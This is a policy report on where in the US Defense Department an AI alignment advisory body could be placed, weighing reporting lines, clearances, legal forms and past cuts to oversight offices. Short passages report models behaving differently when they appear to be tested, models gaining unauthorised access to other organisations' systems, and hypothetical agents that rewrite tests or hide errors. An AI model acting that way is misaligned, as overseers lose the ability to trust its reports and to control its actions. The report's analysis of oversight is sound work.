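# Where in the US Defense Department an AI alignment advisory body could sit

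## What the advisory body would do and what its place in the department decides

An AI alignment advisory body would be a group of security-cleared experts that advises the US Department of Defense on AI systems that may not do what their operators intend, or that may escape their control. (The department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, though a formal change needs an act of Congress.) The members would read test results, question the people who build and use the systems, and write findings for the officials who decide what to buy, field or withdraw. They would have no power to give orders, and all their influence would depend on the officials who give them access, pay them and read their findings. The body's place in the department therefore matters a good deal, perhaps as much as its membership.

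Four parts of the department could plausibly host the advisory body. The host office would arrange the body's access, staff and money. The candidates are the office of the Secretary or Deputy Secretary; the undersecretary for research and engineering, who is the department's chief technology officer; the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research through time-limited programmes; and the Chief Digital and AI Office (the "AI office"), which leads AI adoption across the department.

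### Alignment and loss of control

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. The word also refers to research on achieving this. When a sensor fails, engineers can usually trace the fault to a part, but a poorly aligned system may work competently towards a slightly different goal from the one people gave it. For example, a coding agent told to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests. Because developers train large models rather than writing their behaviour line by line, they learn what a model will do mostly by trying it out.

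That method has a weakness, which shows in Claude Mythos 5.2, one of the strongest current models. Its developer, Anthropic, published the figures in the system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, and the forum writer cheema (2026) discusses them in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed transcripts from automated audits. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10 on whether the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape its actions. About 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, the level at which the internal readouts connect to a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, an earlier model.

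Anthropic's guidance asks its models to behave the same way whether or not they seem to be in a test, so this is a gap between intention and behaviour. It is harder to say how serious the gap is. cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changes the model's conduct. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed with the company that the risk from misalignment remains "low". The finding makes a good test score less useful to buyers, including very large ones like the department, but it does not make the model dangerous.

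Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Published definitions disagree about which outcomes count and how soon to expect them, and an advisory body that issued warnings without choosing a definition would risk raising false alarms. Anthropic disclosed four incidents at the low end of the scale, far from a system that nobody can stop, in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. The company found three of them by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. That search missed some transcripts, and Anthropic did not notice the fourth incident, from January 2026, until August. People cannot correct behaviour they have not noticed, and in this case the developer took about seven months to notice it.

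### Why the members would need clearances

The department classifies much of what the body would have to see, including how it uses AI. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, told a House subcommittee in May 2026 that more than 1.4 million people had used GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform, in its first five months (*Statement by the Honorable Emil Michael*, 2026). That platform runs on a network for sensitive but unclassified material. He also described new agreements with eight American companies to put AI on the department's Secret and Top Secret networks. An expert without a clearance can read about those agreements but cannot find out what the models do on those networks.

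Test results raise a similar difficulty. A report on when a targeting aid fails could also show an adversary how to defeat it, and classification rules let officials protect information about a system's vulnerabilities. Advisers would also need access to intelligence on foreign AI. Whenever they advise delaying a system, someone will reply that a rival is about to field a similar one. Sometimes that will be true, but advisers who cannot read the intelligence will be unable to tell when it is.

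A government agency or an approved contractor must sponsor anyone who seeks a security clearance. The candidate fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, finances, foreign contacts and conduct. Investigators check the answers, an adjudicator decides whether the person is eligible, and the person signs a nondisclosure agreement. The three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, reflect how much a leak could harm national security, from "damage" to "exceptionally grave damage". With narrow exceptions, only US citizens qualify, which excludes many of the people who do alignment research.

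A Top Secret clearance does not by itself give access to any particular file. Whoever holds the information must also decide that the person needs it for an authorised government task, a condition called "need to know". For the most sensitive intelligence and weapons programmes, officials admit only people named on a list. The advisory body's host office can sponsor a clearance and write the task that justifies access, but it cannot decide whether someone needs to know what is in another organisation's files. The armed services hold much of their own test data, and the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency answer to a different undersecretary, the one for intelligence and security. The choice of host matters because the Secretary can order all of them to open their files, while an undersecretary can order only his own organisations and must largely negotiate with the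 rest.

A security clearance also does not entitle the body to a company's trade secrets. Developers hold much of the evidence about their commercial models, and the body would see it only if the department's contracts gave it access.

### The present chain of command

Michael serves under Secretary Pete Hegseth and Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg. His official biography, the Department of War's *Emil Michael*, lists DARPA among the organisations he directly oversees. The AI office reported to the Deputy Secretary until August 2025, when Feinberg moved it under Michael. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) described the change as "an effective demotion".

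Hegseth confirmed the arrangement in a memo on 9 January 2026, *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (Department of War, 2026). He made Michael the department's sole chief technology officer, with power to set technical direction across the department, and put six organisations under his lead. These include DARPA, the AI office and the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military.

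Some reporting lines have since become less clear. In October 2026 a source told Brandi Vincent that the Defense Innovation Unit's new head would report directly to Hegseth (*Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes ‘leave of absence’*, 2026). On 13 November the department renamed the AI office the Super Intelligence Office, following a presidential order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" across government. The office's existing programmes continue, according to the release reprinted by Newsroom America (*Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). Later that month spokespersons did not give Vincent an updated account of the office's structure (*Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, 2026). The best evidence for the office's reporting line is therefore Michael's testimony in May, when he listed the office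 and DARPA as "aligned under my purview".

If that still holds, Michael oversees three of the four possible hosts, which are his own office, DARPA and the AI office. Moving the body among them would change its colleagues, its budget and the length of its projects, but it would still report to the Secretary through Michael. He is responsible for getting AI into use quickly, under a strategy that Hegseth issued in January 2026. Hegseth also told him to review DARPA, the AI office and the other four organisations every year, so that each "earns its place through demonstrated impact on warfighting advantage". An advisory body would have trouble showing such impact, because its best work might lead the department not to field a system.

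Sharing a superior also has advantages. Michael can tell the AI office to change course, which few other people in the department can do. He also has direct access to the Secretary. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that Hegseth, in a speech announcing the reorganisation, said Michael would brief him "face-to-face every day" on the technology competition. Michael could therefore take a finding that persuaded him to the Secretary within a day, but the body would have no obvious other way to get its findings there if he was not persuaded, unless whoever set it up had provided one.

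### Four legal forms

Wherever it sits in the department, the body could be a federal advisory committee, a contracted group, a committee of officials or a permanent office. Its legal form determines who can create it and, more importantly, who can end it.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs most groups that an agency sets up to get advice from people outside the government. The Defense Science Board, which the department merged into the new Science, Technology and Innovation Board (STIB) in 2026, was one such committee. The president or Congress can create a committee, and so can the Secretary after consulting the General Services Administration, which oversees such committees across government. The committee needs a charter that states its task, its cost and the official who receives its advice, and its membership must be fairly balanced in point of view. A government employee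 approves every agenda, attends every meeting and can adjourn it. Meetings are open to the public by default, though the department can close those on classified matters. The Secretary can dissolve a committee he created, and it lapses after two years unless renewed. A committee that Congress has written into law lasts as long as the law provides.

Contracts offer a looser arrangement. JASON, a group of cleared academic scientists that has advised the government on defence science since 1960, works through a contractor that a government office pays to handle the group's administration. The 1972 Act generally does not cover a panel that a contractor selects and runs, so the panel needs no charter, public notice of meetings or test of balance. Members can choose their own colleagues, which helps to keep out political appointees. Any office with money and contracting authority can start such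 a group, and can end it without explaining itself publicly by cancelling the contract or letting it run out.

A committee of officials is the quickest to set up, because the Act exempts groups made up entirely of federal employees, but it is also the quickest to abolish. In the January memo Hegseth abolished the Defense Innovation Steering Group, the Defense Innovation Working Group and a council of technology officers with immediate effect, and replaced them with a new group chaired by Michael. Congress can make a committee harder to abolish by requiring it in law, as it did in December 2025 with the AI Futures Steering Committee, a group of senior defence officials who are to prepare for AI more advanced than any that now exists. A Secretary cannot lawfully abolish that committee by memo. With either kind of committee, the members have other jobs, some may run the programmes under review,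 and few will be specialists in alignment.

A memo or a law can create a permanent office, which has its own staff and budget. A law gives more protection, as shown by two organisations that Hegseth dealt with together in January 2026. A memo of January 2025 had given the head of the Strategic Capabilities Office, which finds new military uses for existing systems, the standing of a separate senior adviser to the department's leaders. Hegseth cancelled that standing in one sentence, a year and three days later. For the Defense Innovation Unit, however, Congress had required in the NDAA for fiscal year 2024, the yearly law that sets defence policy, that the director report to the Secretary "without intervening authority", according to the Congressional Research Service. When Hegseth put the unit under Michael's supervision, he had to add that the supervision was subject to the director's relationships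 in law.

However, the statute did not stop Michael from controlling the unit. He had taken control of it in August 2025, Breaking Defense reported, and in May 2026 he was still telling Congress that it was under his leadership. If Vincent's source is right, the direct line to the Secretary came back into use only in October. Congress can guarantee that the line exists, but it can't make a Secretary use it. A law also doesn't protect a body from neglect, since officials can leave its seats empty and Congress can fail to fund it.

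### Five questions for every host

Any of the four hosts could promise the body independence. These questions look at who actually holds each power over it:

- Who chooses the questions studied? If only the host can commission work, the host can avoid a bad answer by never asking. The thing to look for is whether members can open a study on their own initiative.
- Who grants access? This covers clearances, need-to-know decisions and entry to developers' own data. A body can have a bold charter and still spend months waiting for a test report.
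- Who pays? A sponsor who dislikes one study can decline to fund the next, and the threat is greatest where a single office supplies all the money.
- Who reads the findings first? The first reader can ask for changes, restrict circulation or sit on a report. Much depends on whether the members may also send it to the Secretary or to the congressional committees that oversee the department.
- Who can close the body, and must that person give notice or reasons?

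A placement that does well on one of these questions tends to do worse on another. An official senior enough to give the body access to every file can usually also shut it down, while an office with less power over the body can also do less for it. The fifth question probably deserves the most weight, because advisers who know that one reader can end their work have a reason to soften their advice to that reader, and nobody outside would see it happen.

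## Placement under the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense

An advisory body would have the best access if it reported to the Secretary of Defense or to the Deputy Secretary, who runs much of the department day to day. But it would then depend on one busy person staying interested in a technical subject.

### What direct access gives and what it costs

The main advantage of this placement is the Secretary's authority over the whole department. If a military service refused to release an AI agent's test logs, the body could ask the Secretary to order their release. If the logs showed that the agent was hiding its mistakes, the Secretary could order the service to stop using it.

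In its work on the NDAA for fiscal year 2027, the House Armed Services Committee wants the officials who oversee positioning, navigation and timing (GPS and its alternatives) to report directly to the Deputy Secretary. The committee complained of "a lack of senior oversight" and wrote that receivers keep falling out of step with the satellites because the military services don't give them priority. Alignment could easily be neglected in the same way, because every service is adopting AI and none has the main job of checking that it does what its operators intend.

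A body at this level would also be separate from the offices that buy AI and have schedules to meet, so its members could criticise a programme without criticising the person who signs their contracts. This separation has limits, because Hegseth himself issued the January 2026 AI strategy, and anyone who advised him to hold back a system would be arguing against his own policy.

The most obvious drawback is that a Secretary busy with wars, budgets and personnel would have little time for the body's findings, and a finding about how a model behaves in tests may take an hour to explain. An aide would probably read most of the body's work first and decide what reached the Secretary.

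The body would also depend on one political appointee, who may leave and whose successor may not care about the subject. Even while in office, the appointee can move the body under a lower-ranking official, as Feinberg did with the AI office.

### The AI Futures Steering Committee

Congress has already ordered one AI body at this level. Section 1535 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, told the Secretary to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The full text is in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. It names the holders of 13 posts as members:

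- the Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-ranking US military officer, who are the co-chairs
- the deputy heads of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau
- the undersecretaries for acquisition and sustainment, for research and engineering, and for intelligence and security, plus the comptroller, who is the chief financial officer
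- the head of the AI office

The Secretary can add representatives of the services, "innovation centers" and other parts of the department. Every named member is an official or a serving officer, and the section doesn't require any scientist from outside government. The Secretary could perhaps add one, since the law defines an innovation ecosystem to include universities and companies. But a committee with an outside member might lose its exemption from the Federal Advisory Committee Act.

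Several of the named members also buy AI or command the people who use it, so the committee lacks the independence that makes this placement attractive. The list leaves out the director of operational test and evaluation, whose office oversees realistic trials of new weapons, but the Secretary could add that director.

The law gives the committee six duties:

1. Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI "more advanced than any existing" system, and for reducing its risks. This includes artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most cognitive tasks.
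2. Forecast how AI models and the technologies behind them will develop, from agents to new chip designs.
3. Assess where adversaries are heading with AI, including any attempt to build AGI.
4. Analyse how advanced or general-purpose AI would affect the department's networks, operations and future commanders.
5. Develop a strategy for "risk-informed" adoption and oversight, with guardrails, an estimate of the resources needed and measurable goals.
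6. Analyse the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI and develop ways to counter it.

The adoption strategy comes closest to addressing loss of control. It must assess the effects of AI on commanders, including "the capability for humans to override artificial intelligence" through technical, policy or other controls, but the law doesn't require anyone to build or test an override. The strategy must also set out guardrails that preserve appropriate human decision-making "to the extent practical", which gives the department considerable discretion.

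The section does not mention alignment. The committee could meet its terms with a sound policy on who may switch a system off, without asking whether a model behaves differently when it appears to be in a test. The first duty does not cover models already in use, though the adoption strategy should. Under section 1533, a separate team led by the AI office must assess the larger systems.

The committee must meet at least once every three months. The Deputy Secretary must send its findings to the congressional defence committees by 31 January 2027 in an unclassified report, which may have a classified annex. The Deputy Secretary must also publish the unclassified part. All the section's requirements and powers end on 31 December 2027.

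#### How Congress changed the original bill

Much of the law's language on control was missing from the first version, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), which Senator Mike Rounds introduced on 31 July 2025 as a bill for an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". The bill had the same co-chairs, named members, reporting date and end date as the final law. It listed five duties and called for "ethical and policy guardrails", but it didn't mention human override or set a minimum number of meetings. It devoted more space to funding than the final law does, suggesting purchase commitments, loans and loan guarantees as ways to pay for adoption.

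Congress then added the quarterly meetings, the assessment of human override, and the duty to write a policy on evaluation and risk. It also removed the definition of AGI, so the enacted text uses the term without defining it (Kraus, 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*). This may help because the committee can study a worrying system without first agreeing on whether it counts as AGI. The changes made the committee's questions more relevant to alignment but did not add anyone with the expertise to answer them.

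#### Whether the committee has met

Senator Jim Banks took an early interest. On 3 March 2026 he wrote to Hegseth to suggest areas for the committee to study, and asked for a staff briefing within 60 days. His letter, in Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), proposes six subjects:

- China's progress at the frontier of AI, and how well the United States can measure it
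- what Chinese scientists and officials think about advanced AI
- whether AI that does AI research could give one side a lasting lead
- the security practices of Chinese developers
- how China might sabotage American AI development
- how to detect secret development or deployment

Some of these questions overlap with an alignment body's interests, especially the one about AI that speeds up its own development. None of them is about whether the department's own systems might act against their operators' intentions. If the letter indicates what Congress will press the committee about, the committee is likely to spend much of its time on China.

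It is unclear whether the committee exists in more than name. Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026) called it "nascent" in March. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) reported in July that no public material up to 30 June showed whether the department had met the April deadline or held a first meeting. Nothing published since appears to settle the question. The law doesn't require an announcement when the committee forms or meets, so the lack of one doesn't show that the department ignored the law. But the report is due in less than two months, and outsiders can't tell whether anyone is writing it.

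Even a committee that began on time would have had little opportunity to do much. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own, and Basumallik and colleagues calculated that it might meet only three or four times before its report is due. They expect its busy senior members to be tempted to send subordinates, who might write a report that satisfies Congress and put off the harder disagreements. But they note that the department has used such committees to spur action on software modernisation and autonomous systems. They also see an opportunity in the eleven months between the report and the committee's end date, if members of Congress keep asking questions.

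The committee's members can give orders across the whole department, but it has no analysts. An alignment body, which would have analysts but no authority to give orders, could serve as the committee's expert staff. Its findings would then have a regular place on the agenda of the Deputy Secretary and the services' second-in-command officers. This is probably the quickest way to set up a useful body at the top of the department. However, the committee's legal basis expires at the end of 2027, so the body would need another basis within about a year.

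An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee in June 2026 would put the work at a lower level, with the head of the AI office leading the department's preparations for AGI.

### The operational test office

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the "test office") provides the best evidence on whether reporting directly to the Secretary protects unwelcome findings. It oversees trials of whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. Congress created it in 1983 after failures that included the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam, and made it an independent authority that reports directly to the Secretary and to Congress. This history comes from an August 2026 letter to Hegseth from Representative Donald Norcross and the Office of Senator Warren (2026). A new alignment body would probably not get protections this strong.

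On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to make cuts. The order reduced its authorised civilian posts from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). It also left the office with 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader*. Contractor support was to end within seven days.

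#### The department's case

Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the office. He believed that these slowed the delivery of good weapons to troops and that removing them would save more than $300 million a year. The Defense Department acknowledged in a letter to Warren that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, took part in the review.

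There is a serious argument behind this. Soldiers who wait two more years for a better weapon have to fight with the old one until then, and oversight that repeats a service's own testing may add delay but little safety. Hegseth made the general point in a November 2025 speech, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) linked the cuts to the wider overhaul of weapons buying that he announced in that speech.

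The argument depends on what the office lost. If Hegseth removed only duplicated work, the quality of oversight should have stayed about the same.

#### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the results between January and June 2026. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concludes that the reorganisation streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. The staff who assess individual weapons told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, work in fields they didn't know well, or both. They thought this made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". Electronic warfare was one of the fields where little expertise remained.

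The office also lost some access to information. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research centre, held the test data under contract, and when work on the contract stopped, the office's staff struggled to access it for about two months. Cuts to secure workspace also made it harder to handle classified programmes. An alignment body would be vulnerable to both problems because nearly everything it read would be classified and much of it would be stored on other organisations' computers.

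The office also lost standing. Before the cuts, its deputy directors belonged to the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of career officials, and ranked roughly with two-star generals. Hegseth's reorganisation abolished those posts, and lower-ranking staff took on the deputies' work alongside their own. GAO found that the senior deputies had put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapons programmes and kept it running steadily through changes of administration. The director's line to the Secretary had therefore given the office only part of its influence, and much of the rest came from having people senior enough to argue with a general without involving the Secretary.

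The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, according to GAO. The staff cuts do not explain the whole drop, because some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended. The office decided that others no longer needed oversight, and it is hard to know how many of those decisions a fully staffed office would have made.

Much of the evidence also comes from staff who had lost colleagues and had reasons to stress the harm, although the post numbers and the interrupted contract don't depend on their opinions. Defense News noted that GAO identified a risk but no confirmed case of a weapon reaching troops with a problem that testers had missed. It would be surprising if such a case had come to light with only a year of data.

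#### A partial recovery

The office has regained some posts. GAO's figures add up to 45 authorised civilian posts in January 2026, and Defense News reported that the office had reached that number by September 2025. The unit that assesses cyber security went from ten posts to five and then back to nine, while the unit for land and expeditionary warfare went from 19 to four and has regained only one.

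Congress also intervened. It required the Secretary, in section 904 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026, to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. It also told the office, in a statement accompanying the 2026 appropriations law, to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected testing. The office had not delivered that report by May 2026.

The office then removed all of its public reports from its website, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, August 2026). These annual reports had showed the public which weapons were failing their tests. Congress should still receive an unclassified version, because the law requires the office to provide one, but journalists and outside engineers can no longer read it on the office's site.

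#### The critics' reply

Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the reorganisation "reckless and damaging" when Hegseth announced it. In their August letter, Warren and Norcross, also Democrats, wrote that the department had produced no analysis to justify the cuts, and asked who had calculated the $300 million saving. They also argued that GAO's audit showed the department was not complying with section 904, and called on Hegseth to restore the posts and the public reports.

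The complaint about missing analysis has some support from outside the dispute. In a separate review of civilian job cuts across the department, GAO found no plan to assess their effects, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*. An official replied that the department was evaluating the findings.

The critics seem to be right on this point. The department may have had a good case for a smaller test office, but it hasn't published evidence that 30 was the right number, and the later return to 45 suggests it wasn't. That doesn't mean Hegseth cut the office because he disliked its findings. He was reducing civilian staff across the department, and there is no public evidence that a particular test result prompted the order. The distinction may not matter much for an advisory body, because department-wide cuts can leave just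 as few people to write unwelcome reports.

#### The next defence law

The NDAA for fiscal year 2027 addresses the subject again. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 in July 2026, and a vote to bring the Senate's version to the floor failed, according to POGO (2026), a group that campaigns for government oversight. In *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, Smith (2026) reported the release of a final text on 8 December. Both chambers still had to pass the text, and the president had to sign it.

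Section 212 of that text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), covers the test office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports. The House committee's June version, in Bill Sponsor's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), had a section on the deputy directors only. The final text added the annual reports to that section after the office had taken them offline. Another section of the final text concerns a repository for test data, and GAO had also raised the lack of one with Congress.

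This response is fairly encouraging but slow. Even if the president signs the bill before the end of December, about nineteen months will have passed since Hegseth's order.

### The Office of Net Assessment

The Office of Net Assessment resembles an alignment body more closely than the test office does. It was small by the department's standards, studied dangers that might be decades away, and wrote mainly for the Secretary. Its task in 1973, when it was founded, was to provide independent assessments of the military competition with the Soviet Union. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, estimated that it had about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million.

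On 13 March 2025 Hegseth ordered the closure of the Office of Net Assessment. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth orders disestablishing of Office of Net Assessment* (2025) reported that his memo reassigned the civilian staff to other jobs, sent the military staff back to their services and cancelled related contracts.

The department presented this as the first step in a reform. According to *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment* (Bertuca, 2025), its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department would rebuild the office to fit the department's strategic priorities. He also said the decision would focus resources on the "most pressing national security challenges" while keeping the office accountable and efficient. A new Secretary is entitled to want different questions studied, and an office that keeps the same outlook for decades may well need new people.

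Critics replied that the office had been valuable because it didn't follow current priorities. In *Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust*, Krepinevich urged the department to reconsider the closure, citing the office's record, which includes foreseeing China's military challenge several decades early. An office that studied only the pressing concerns of the time would have had little reason to look at China so soon. But Krepinevich is writing about the office's successes, and a fair assessment would also count its forecasts that proved wrong.

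The office has since reopened with a smaller budget, according to a March 2026 copy of the Wikipedia article *Office of Net Assessment*. This is weak evidence, and it doesn't show how many of the original staff returned or whether they can still choose their own subjects.

An alignment body would have trouble recovering from even a temporary closure. Few people have both a security clearance and a background in alignment research, and those who do can easily find work at AI companies, so a rebuilt body might have very little of the original's expertise. Members who relied on the body to sponsor their clearances would need a new sponsor, and officials would have to decide again what classified information each of them needed to know.

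### What a law would need to protect

Some of these losses suggest terms that Congress could write into law for an alignment body at this level. Hegseth's order to the test office singled out "non-statutory" functions, so any duty that the law doesn't spell out is easy to cut. For example, the law doesn't expressly give the test office oversight of programmes in the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for buying weapons. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 such programmes. Congress would need to spell out each of the alignment body's important duties, and its right to examine systems that the department is buying quickly.

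Provisions on money and staff need similar precision. Section 904 requires a "sufficient" budget request for the test office, but the Secretary prepares the request, so he initially decides what is sufficient. A minimum number of posts would be harder to dispute, although it might leave the body overstaffed if its work shrank. Congress could also require the department to keep the test data itself and to publish the unclassified findings by a fixed date.

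This would make the body harder to weaken quietly and give Congress something specific to enforce, but it would not oblige a Secretary to follow the advice.

The Deputy Secretary is probably a better person for the body to report to than the Secretary. He has somewhat less authority, but he already co-chairs the steering committee and has to sign its report, so he has a reason to read the body's work. A right to take serious findings to the Secretary and to Congress would give the body recourse if he chose not to act on them.

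## Placement under the research and engineering undersecretary

An advisory body under the undersecretary for research and engineering would have less authority than one under the Deputy Secretary but much more technical help. The undersecretary's office employs scientists and engineers, has experience running outside science boards, and oversees both DARPA and the AI office. But Emil Michael, the current undersecretary, is also responsible for deploying AI quickly, so the body's warnings to him would often conflict with his own plans.

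### The case for this host

If the body suspected that an AI agent was hiding errors from its users, it would need a copy of the agent, secure computers to run it on and people who can design a fair test. Michael could order the AI office to hand over the agent and ask DARPA to fund research on the underlying problem, both without involving the Secretary. If the test confirmed the suspicion, he could tell the AI office to withdraw the agent.

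Michael's office also oversees the Test Resource Management Center, which looks after the department's test ranges. The House's final text of the fiscal year 2027 NDAA would place a repository for test data at this center. If the bill becomes law and the armed services put their AI test results in the repository, an advisory body under the same undersecretary might not have to ask each service for them separately.

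The House Armed Services Committee also proposed that the undersecretary certify research budgets and set standards for how much each part of the department should spend on science and technology. An undersecretary who cared about alignment could have used these powers to press the services to fund it. The negotiators probably weakened the proposal, since the heading of the equivalent section in the final text replaces "certification" with "guidance".

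Any board of outside experts needs clearances, secure rooms, travel and public notices, and the undersecretary's office already arranges these for the Science, Technology and Innovation Board (STIB). The office's predecessor took on JASON, the group of cleared academic scientists, in 2002 after the group's break with DARPA. Physics Today's *JASON Back in Business with New Defense Contract* (2002) put the value of that first contract at $3.3 million. A new body could probably start work here months sooner than at a host that had to learn the rules.

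### The conflict between adoption and warning

Suppose the AI office has promised to put the same agent on the department's Secret network by March, but the body advises that testing will take until June. To follow that advice, Michael, who also took a leading part in the department's dispute with Anthropic over limits on the military use of its models, would have to miss his own deadline. He might well accept the delay, since he would share the blame if the agent failed. But the delay would be obvious at once, while the failure might never happen, or might happen under his successor.

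Making one official responsible for both speed and safety can be an advantage. He can fix a fault before anyone signs a contract and weigh the drawbacks of waiting against the risk of going ahead. An official who only handled warnings would have to persuade someone else to act on each one. The arrangement works as long as the undersecretary wants to hear bad news, but the body would have no protection if that changed. The office's treatment of its existing advisers gives some idea of what to expect.

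### The Science, Technology and Innovation Board

#### How the department formed it

Hegseth approved the merger that created STIB on 29 January 2026. One of the merged boards, the Defense Science Board, dated from 1956, had up to 40 members and wrote detailed technical studies. The Defense Innovation Board dated from 2016, had up to 20 members, mostly from the private sector, and gave broader advice, according to the magazine Aerospace America. The Department of War complained of "indecisive overlapping groups" and promised a board "built on speed and clarity" in *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026).

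Two boards can duplicate each other's work or give a Secretary conflicting advice. Stan Soloway, a consultant who served on another of the department's boards, told Aerospace America that he understood the wish to consolidate but that each board had played "a unique role". An alignment body would have more in common with the Defense Science Board, because establishing why a model misbehaves may take months.

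STIB has two permanent subcommittees, which Science, Technology and Innovation Board's *Current Efforts* (2026) dates to 30 January:

- The Subcommittee on Strategic Options looks for ideas and capabilities that would help to ensure "U.S. operational dominance". Its subjects include space, cyber operations, electronic warfare, undersea systems and deterrence.
- The Subcommittee on National Security Innovation advises on emerging technologies, on commercial methods the department could copy, and on how new products get from companies into military use.

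Neither subcommittee's task mentions AI or AI testing. Alignment would fit best under emerging technologies, but that subcommittee's main interest is in helping the department innovate.

#### Who sits on it

By May 2026 Hegseth had approved 33 appointments. The Department of War said it had chosen the latest members for their "disruptive mindset" and called their mix of skills essential for "bypassing bureaucratic blockers". The department could easily see an advisory body that asked for three more months of testing as one of those blockers.

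Several members know a good deal about AI, but none of the 33 appears to have specialised in alignment or loss of control. Steven Walker and Victoria Coleman both directed DARPA. Daniel Javorsek, a retired Air Force colonel, managed a DARPA programme called Air Combat Evolution, which developed AI that flies dogfights and studied how far pilots trust it. His experience probably comes closest to alignment, because a pilot who trusts an autopilot too much will fail to correct it. Other members include a former Deputy Secretary, a former acting Secretary and at least one venture capitalist.

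The chair, Milan Nikolich, works at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. From 2018 to 2020 he was director of defense research and engineering for research and technology, in the office he now advises. That experience should help him get answers from the office, though an outsider might find it easier to criticise it.

#### How it gets its work and reports

The board first met from 12 to 14 May in Huntsville, Alabama, to discuss a missile test site on Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific. According to the Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026), the undersecretary consulted the department's lawyers and decided in writing to close the meeting to the public because the classified and unclassified material could not reasonably be separated. This was a sensible reason, and an alignment body would have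 to close many of its own meetings. But closed meetings prevent outsiders from seeing what the members advised or whether anyone listened. The undersecretary's office did not answer Aerospace America's questions about the board.

*Senate Bill 4784* (2026), a version of the NDAA for fiscal year 2027 that would write STIB into law, gives the fullest account of how the board would operate. The board would advise senior officials "in response to taskings", and the bill does not give members a right to start studies themselves. Congress can also assign work, and it assigned the board's first two studies.

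To create a panel on alignment, either the undersecretary or the official who handles the department's board appointments would have to sign a written decision setting out its task. The panel could report only to the full board, not directly to the undersecretary, the Secretary or Congress. The board would discuss the panel's findings at a formally announced meeting and then report to the Secretary through the undersecretary.

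Aerospace America reported that the board expects to meet about eight times a year, so a panel might wait six or seven weeks for the next meeting. The Senate bill requires only four meetings a year, which could stretch the wait to three months. That delay is acceptable for a study of a test range but much too long for a fault in an AI agent that people are already using, so the panel would need a way to send urgent findings without waiting for the board.

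Former members of such boards doubt that formal arrangements matter most. Will Roper, who sat on the Defense Innovation Board from 2022 to 2025, told Aerospace America that a board can be "hugely impactful" or "a complete nothing burger", depending on the effort its members make and whether the department's leaders welcome advice. He is probably right when the department's leaders want a board's help, but formal rights matter more when they don't.

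#### A study of its own host's organisation

The board's other early study will show how freely it can advise on the undersecretary's own interests. Section 907 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026, which Congress passed before the merger, requires the board to determine how the Office of the Secretary should organise digital engineering and software delivery for the whole department. The members must assess the organisations that now do this work, consider reorganisations, and recommend how to manage any changes. A similar provision in Congress Docket's *Defense Science Board study on optimal organizational structure for digital engineering solutions* gave the job to the Defense Science Board and expressly covered the development and deployment of AI systems.

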